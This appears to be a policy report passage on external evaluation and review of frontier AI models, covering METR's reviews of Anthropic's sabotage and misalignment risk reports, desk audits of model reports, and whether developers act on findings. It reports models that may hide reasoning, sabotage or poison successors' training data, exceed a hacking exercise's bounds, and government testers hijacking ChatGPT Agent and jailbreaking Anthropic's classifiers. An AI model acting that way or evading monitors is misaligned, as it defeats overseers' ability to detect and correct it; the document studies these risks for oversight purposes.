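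OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. This is useful because a low success rate can sound safer than it is. If an attempt costs $2 and works 1% of the time, a success costs about $200, which many criminals could afford.

Most of this is good advice, even though it comes from a company whose models the evaluators test. OpenAI's warning that a test with too large a budget can exaggerate a danger is true if the likely attackers are amateurs, but a developer could also use it to dismiss an unwelcome result. Evaluators should therefore set the budget before they see any scores.

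The guidance also doesn't try to resolve some of the hardest cases, such as how outsiders should test for misalignment, where it matters most whether the model recognizes the test. The five hazards mainly concern whether a score is accurate. OpenAI also asks evaluators to describe how closely the test matches the wider claim the score is meant to support, but they often can't do that without something like the laboratory trial.

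### What access, money and volume would cure

More access would help evaluators most with refusals and leaked answers. For example, an evaluator with the training data can search it for the test questions. Evaluators can also catch some cheating by reading the model's raw reasoning, but METR had access to this for GPT-5.6 Sol and still couldn't produce a reliable estimate.

More funding would pay for larger computing budgets, new private questions, and people to check the marking. It would also pay for more laboratory trials, but the results would not be ready before a model's launch. The evidence would be less out of date if developers agreed to wait for the results, or if evaluators ran trials continuously on the newest models available.

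The main strength of commercial services is the number of tests they can run, which reduces random error and finds faults that ordinary prompts trigger only rarely. But if a test measures the wrong thing, running it more times makes the result more precise, not more relevant. Even a million ordinary prompts may also miss a fault that appears only when an attacker builds a prompt to trigger it.

None of the three would settle what counts as "serious help", which competent people can disagree about even when they have the same results. Nor would they guarantee that a model behaves the same outside a test, or that nobody will invent a better attack next year. No evaluator can test the original claim directly, because that would mean giving the model to people who want to carry out a biological attack and waiting to see whether they succeed.

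## Who should review the evaluations

Nobody can test such a claim directly, so an evaluation reviewer has to judge whether the indirect evidence for it is strong enough. The best public examples are METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low.

### How a review works

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Claude models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

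A reviewer first restates the claim and breaks it into parts that could be wrong. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated 16 claims. Nine concerned particular routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Three were general reasons for reassurance: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. For most claims, METR separately rated the evidence, the reasoning and how much it agreed. METR classed an objection as critical only if it was likely to change the main conclusion, and it raised no critical objections.

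The reviewer then lists the assumptions behind the argument. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, and that nobody had altered its written reasoning or trained it to look harmless. METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the answers, but an interview with one volunteer is weak evidence about a whole company.

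The checklist still exposed an important error. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. METR's request for details prompted the company to investigate. It found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the problem.

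Reviewers also need to see raw data, such as test transcripts or individual survey answers. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job within three months, even with better supporting software. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out in March that five had originally answered differently, with three saying it was likely and two that it was already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them, and METR worried that they might have felt pressured.

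METR received the questionnaire itself for its next review, in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The answer of an employee who put the chance at 45% would therefore have counted as evidence of safety. The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a danger threshold in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

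METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as answering no, though that employee had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated the mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to no. Even in May, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

Next, the reviewer should repeat a sample of the work, choosing the sample themselves so that the developer can't pick the best examples. A reviewer might re-mark 60 test transcripts chosen at random, which costs far less than running the tests again. If all 60 original marks are right, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the marks are wrong.

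METR did little of this in the pilot. It considered running Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of examples of bad behaviour, but decided that the examples didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. METR could find gaps in Anthropic's argument, but it mostly had to trust the company's numbers.

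During the March review, Anthropic privately told METR that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably scored lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

Finally, the reviewer states how confident it is that the conclusion is true and, separately, whether the developer's evidence establishes it. In May METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed partly because of its own tests, and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so it can't help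 anyone decide whether to release a model.

### From the 2025 pilot to October 2026

| METR's review | What METR saw beyond the public report | Did it agree that risk was low? | Its view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one interview | Yes | Rigorous enough overall |
| March 2026, on sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes | Several claims weak without more work |
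| May 2026, on automated research | Survey questions, some internal monitoring results | Yes | Inadequate without outside evidence |
| October 2026, on misalignment | Internal version of the report | Yes, as a best guess | Far from adequate |
| November 2026, on automated research | Private report and extensive other data | Yes, though the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Much of it open to several interpretations |

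METR agreed every time that the risk was low, but its reasons became less reassuring. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

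METR already relied partly on a model's limited capabilities in 2025. It thought Opus 4 might have misaligned habits that never appeared in its written reasoning, but considered them unlikely to cause serious sabotage, partly for that reason. This reason will stop applying as models improve. A developer will then need good evidence about its safeguards or its models' goals, and METR did not find enough of either in the 2026 report.

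The pilot was the more thorough of the two reviews, taking about ten weeks and including several rounds of questions and revisions. Jurkovic and colleagues described theirs as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. With more access, they might have been less critical, because private answers can settle objections. In March, such answers led METR to drop at least three objections and downgrade another. More access might also have revealed another problem like the one with the chain of thought.

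Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed in October and November, also includes Claude's review of the company's case on misalignment. Claude's objections could be useful because people can check them, but its approval is very weak evidence, since a model with hidden bad goals would have every reason to approve.

### What the private evidence changed

Private evidence made METR less worried in one case and more cautious in another. In March, METR was concerned that some of Anthropic's training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of an automated scan of those tasks, which had failed on 4% of them. People had done a basic check of that 4%, and METR downgraded its objection. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. After seeing private details of how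 the training had changed, METR decided that Opus 4.5's behaviour offered no strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Private evidence can also show that a true statement is misleading, as with Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It could see this by reading both versions of the report, without running a test.

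In the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions, and METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment were much heavier. METR's better access gave its conclusions a firmer basis but made them harder for anyone else to check.

### What desk reviews found

Reviewers with no private access can still examine what developers publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger. Two analysts scored most tests independently, all three authors settled the differences, and the companies could comment on the results.

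Of STREAM's criteria, 23 applied. At least one report fully met eight of them for at least one test, and another eight were only partly met at best. No report met the remaining seven. Individual tests did worse than this combined score suggests:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for the best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

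These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so others were probably worse. None of the three included an example question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because a developer that hasn't said which results would indicate danger can explain away almost any score.

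Missing details can also change what a score seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the models had to choose only one answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, ran both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini's results with those of its older models but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. Their comparison isn't perfect, because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did.

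STREAM assesses how well a developer describes its tests, so a bad test with a full description could still score well. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, examined the reasoning behind developers' safety claims in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that the same three companies usually failed to explain why strong results in biology and hacking still indicated safety. The Gemini scores are a good example of this problem.

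*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators state who they are, what they covered, how they worked, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. Most of the existing reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important context, such as evaluators' conflicts of interest and their access to the model.

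Some of this has improved. METR's recent reviews begin by stating what it saw and what Anthropic could redact, and SecureBio printed human scores beside those of GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's ratings of Anthropic's two sabotage reports also suggest that disclosure has improved more than reasoning:

| Claims with at least one significant problem | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the information provided | 3 of 16 | 0 of 15 |
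| In the reasoning | 3 of 16 | 8 of 15 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. The 2025 ratings apply to a report Anthropic had already revised in response to METR's comments, while the March ratings apply to the version before revision. Opus 4.6 was also more capable, which made it harder to prove that the risk was low.

### Choosing a reviewer

State standards bodies are best placed to write the rules that reviewers apply. In January 2026 NIST and CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, covering how to choose them, run them and report the results. A reviewer who can show that a developer broke an agreed rule is more persuasive than one who can only say they would have done things differently. But the guidance doesn't cover the harder step of arguing from a benchmark score that the risk of catastrophe is low. CAISI would also struggle to review companies' reports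 in public, since the administration has stopped it from publishing its own assessments.

Research evaluators understand that harder step best. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, and its *Updates* list a 2025 review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss. But METR's expertise is narrow. In May, it said it didn't know enough about weapons and cybersecurity to investigate whether AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

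Academics could fill some of the gaps, because they can review public reports without a developer's permission and many have skills that AI evaluators lack. A specialist in survey design would probably have quickly spotted the leading title and the missing low-probability answers in Anthropic's questionnaire. But academics need an invitation to see private evidence, like everyone else, and many would be reluctant to do months of work that a company could stop them from publishing.

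The British government is trying to create a profession for this kind of work. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it favours certifying or registering individual professionals over accrediting firms, partly because the standards for judging firms are still immature. It also plans a code of ethics and a skills framework for these professionals. Someone who could lose a certificate would have a personal reason to resist pressure from a client. But an exam can only test knowledge that the field agrees on, and the field agrees on little about hidden misalignment, so certified professionals would at first be more useful for routine checks.

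For now, a good review of a full risk report needs a team. A research evaluator could lead it, with academics checking the statistics and separate specialists reviewing the sections on weapons and hacking.

### Reviewing one's own tests

A test's designers are often the quickest to notice that someone has misused it, as SecureBio's rerun of the virology test showed. They are in a worse position to judge whether the test measures danger, because finding that it doesn't would mean admitting a fault in their own work, and could lose them customers if they sell the test. A fair compromise would be for designers to check how a developer ran their test and for someone else to interpret the score.

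Reviewers can also end up judging their own advice. METR comments on Anthropic's drafts, and the company revises them. After one revision in March, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. It published its reviews of both versions, so readers could see what the report was like before METR helped improve it. METR also recommends new experiments, which it may later have to assess if Anthropic adopts them. An occasional review by someone else would help catch any mistakes that METR and Anthropic share.

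Buck's proposal to keep testers and reviewers in separate organisations would avoid most of these conflicts, but it would have made the May review harder. METR said that without outside evidence, including its own test results, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information before agreeing that the risk was very low. A reviewer with no tests of its own would need the right to demand that information.

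## Whether anyone acts on what evaluators find

A reviewer can tell a developer that its evidence is weak, and a tester can show that its safeguards fail, but the developer usually decides what happens next. OpenAI describes outside assessments as "helping to inform" its decisions about release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers gave Google DeepMind their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

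A developer's safety framework could commit it to a particular response to what evaluators find, but most are too vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Readers could hardly predict from the commitments what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that copied the best current practice on every point would score 54%, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness.

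### The Belfer Center's count

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* provides the best evidence on what companies do with bad results. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published it in November 2026. Casper also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access.

The four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from these reports. They classed a finding as adverse if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard that would count as credible under developers' own safety frameworks. By this definition, 211 findings were adverse, and 179 of those met criteria for significant risk that the researchers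 had set in advance.

Judging findings by the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for companies to dismiss them as trivial. But because the frameworks are vague, the researchers must have used their own judgement in some cases. The method also leaves out harms that the frameworks don't mention.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a "specific and proportionate" response from the company. To qualify, the company had to have publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly credited the finding. They found such a response to 25 findings and none to the other 154 (86.0%).

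Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 (19%) had some identifiable effect on policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. Policymakers' percentage is higher than companies', but that doesn't mean they responded better, because the test for policy uptake was looser and covered more findings.

These figures combine all three kinds of evaluator. Separate figures for each would be useful, because a government institute with a testing agreement can talk to a developer's engineers every week, while an academic may have only a public email address. Companies probably respond more often to the institutes, but this can't be confirmed from the combined figures.

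### Fixes that nobody announced

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that the study counted as having no response. Suppose a professor reports a jailbreak, and the developer retrains its filter and mentions "improved robustness" in the notes for its next version. Customers are safer, but the study would count no response because the developer didn't credit the professor.

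Some findings also need no new response. A model that scores high on a biology test may already have safeguards that block such questions, or the company may have since withdrawn it. For findings from August 2026, companies had at most about three months to make a fix before the study came out.

The choice of reports could bias the result in either direction. Evaluators often report security flaws only to the company, and the study would miss those findings if nobody published them. Some of these private findings led to quick repairs, while others may have led to nothing and stayed secret under confidentiality agreements.

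If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 significant findings, or 43%, would remain. To have dealt with 90% of the 179, companies would have had to fix 136 of the 154 without publicly crediting the finding. That seems unlikely, since a company can win trust by announcing a repair, although its lawyers may not want it to admit the flaw.

The true response rate is therefore probably well above 14%, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently, in ways that others can verify and trace to an evaluator's finding. This is still a serious criticism, because if a company doesn't announce a fix, the evaluator doesn't know to check it and other developers with the same weakness don't learn from it.

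### Two findings that changed a product

In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they were logged in to. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

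The other case concerns the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that attack.

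Both accounts come from the companies, which published them on the same day. CAISI has since said that its work led to concrete security improvements, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

UK AISI also checked OpenAI's fixes that summer. It attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, then attacked them again after OpenAI had strengthened them. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI says the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. But OpenAI didn't have to arrange such a re-test again, and UK AISI didn't get a proper one for GPT-5.5.

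These findings were also unusually easy to act on. A security flaw is specific, the tester can demonstrate it, and the company wants it fixed as much as anyone does. By contrast, a finding that a model is inclined to behave badly may have no obvious fix, and the safest response might be to delay a profitable release.

UK AISI's hacking test in July 2026 produced a finding of this harder kind. In 122 runs with seven models, the institute found 19 actions that clearly went beyond the exercise, according to *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic replied that the set-up didn't represent any model it had deployed, and OpenAI said the conditions didn't reflect typical use.

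Both replies made a fair point, which UK AISI had also made in its report. But neither described a repair, so neither would count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition. Anthropic did publish a much fuller and more critical assessment in October.

### How other industries follow up a bad result

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American law has versions of these in all five industries:

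| Industry | Duty to respond, and deadline | Check afterwards | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | A warning letter asks for a written reply within 15 working days | Re-inspection, sometimes at the company's expense | Order a recall or suspend a factory's registration |
| Drugs | Makers must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days | Further inspections, and new studies if the regulator orders them | Withdraw approval |
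| Energy (nuclear) | Operators answer a notice of violation in writing, usually within 30 days | Inspectors based at the plant check the repair | Order a shutdown or revoke the licence |
| Transport (aviation) | Airlines must carry out a safety directive by its deadline | Inspectors check maintenance records | Ground a type of aircraft |
| Finance (listed companies) | The board has one business day to tell the regulator after its auditor formally reports an illegal act that managers failed to remedy | Yearly audits, and inspections of the auditors | Suspend trading in the shares |

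In each industry, someone must act by a set date after a bad result, and someone else can find out whether they did. Frontier developers in the United States mostly have no such duty. The FRONTIER Act would come closest to creating one, because it would give developers a fixed deadline to reply to each report.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but can't order airlines or manufacturers to change anything. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, however, the Secretary must by law answer in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board publishes the recommendation and tracks what happens to it. Congress could give CAISI the same right to an answer without making it a regulator. If a similar record had existed for AI, the Belfer Center's researchers wouldn't have had to search for company responses one by one.

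Aviation regulators let Boeing itself certify much of the 737 MAX. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which argues for testing AI models throughout their life cycle, is therefore too generous when it says that aviation rejects manufacturers' own assurances. Its comparison with medicines works better, since monitoring after approval catches side effects that trials missed.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* gives two reasons why such comparisons are imperfect. AI models change quickly, and experts disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Both make deadlines and re-inspections harder to copy. A 30-day deadline is no use if the developer replaces the model in three weeks. An inspector can look at a repaired pipe, but a retrained model that passes the same test may have learned only to pass that test, so the re-test needs new questions and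 new attacks.

### What an auditor can get by contract

A private auditor could get much of this without a new law, if the developer agreed before the testing began. Their contract could require the developer to answer every serious finding in writing within two weeks, and to give the auditor access to the repaired version and enough time to attack it. It could also let the auditor publish a list of unresolved findings. Transluce can already publish OpenAI's refusals to give it access, so letting an auditor publish refusals to fix a problem would be a modest extension.

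An auditor could ask for a contract clause delaying a model's release until it has been re-tested. But the two sides could agree to drop the clause the week before launch, when the developer would have the most reason to push for dropping it. If the developer broke the clause, the auditor would have to sue the company it depends on for access, and might not win until the model had been on sale for months. The contract also wouldn't bind a rival developer that had never signed one.

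Financial auditors depend on their clients in the same way, and the law partly compensates for this. If an auditor formally reports an illegal act to the client's board and the board doesn't pass the report on to the regulator, the auditor must do so. An AI auditor could negotiate permission to warn officials, but only a law can stop the client from negotiating to remove that permission.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry body, something between a contract and a regulator, to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers.

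FINRA is a private body that can fine or expel its members. Those penalties work because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, and because a government agency supervises FINRA. An AI body that developers could leave freely would have much weaker penalties. Hassabis's model therefore needs the state as well, although officials wouldn't have to run the tests.

### Powers that need the state

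Only a government can compel a developer that has signed no agreement, or take a model off the market against its maker's wishes. The EU has the clearest set of these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office can evaluate models, demand documents, order corrective measures and fine developers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had never before raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

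Officials can use these powers only if they hear about a problem. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Commission couldn't enforce that duty until 2 August, after the attack. The Commission has since opened separate channels for whistleblowers and public complaints. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was treating such incidents as the first test of the new powers.

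In June 2026 the American government showed that it could act on a finding very quickly, but it went from the finding to a ban with no step in between. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commerce Department had received a report of a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which was apparently why it issued its order against Mythos and Fable. Anthropic disputed the concern. Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), adds that the company had already given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks.

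An ordinary inspection system would have given Anthropic a deadline to answer the report and had an independent tester check the exploit. The order also restricted the wrong people. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a critic named Toner says the export control cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

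The AI Act has a more useful intermediate step. Before ordering corrective measures, the AI Office can open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. The company's own engineers still design the repair, which was the main advantage of the voluntary fixes of 2025, but the company now risks a fine if it breaks its commitment. Someone still has to check that the repair works, and the AI Office is short of staff to do it.
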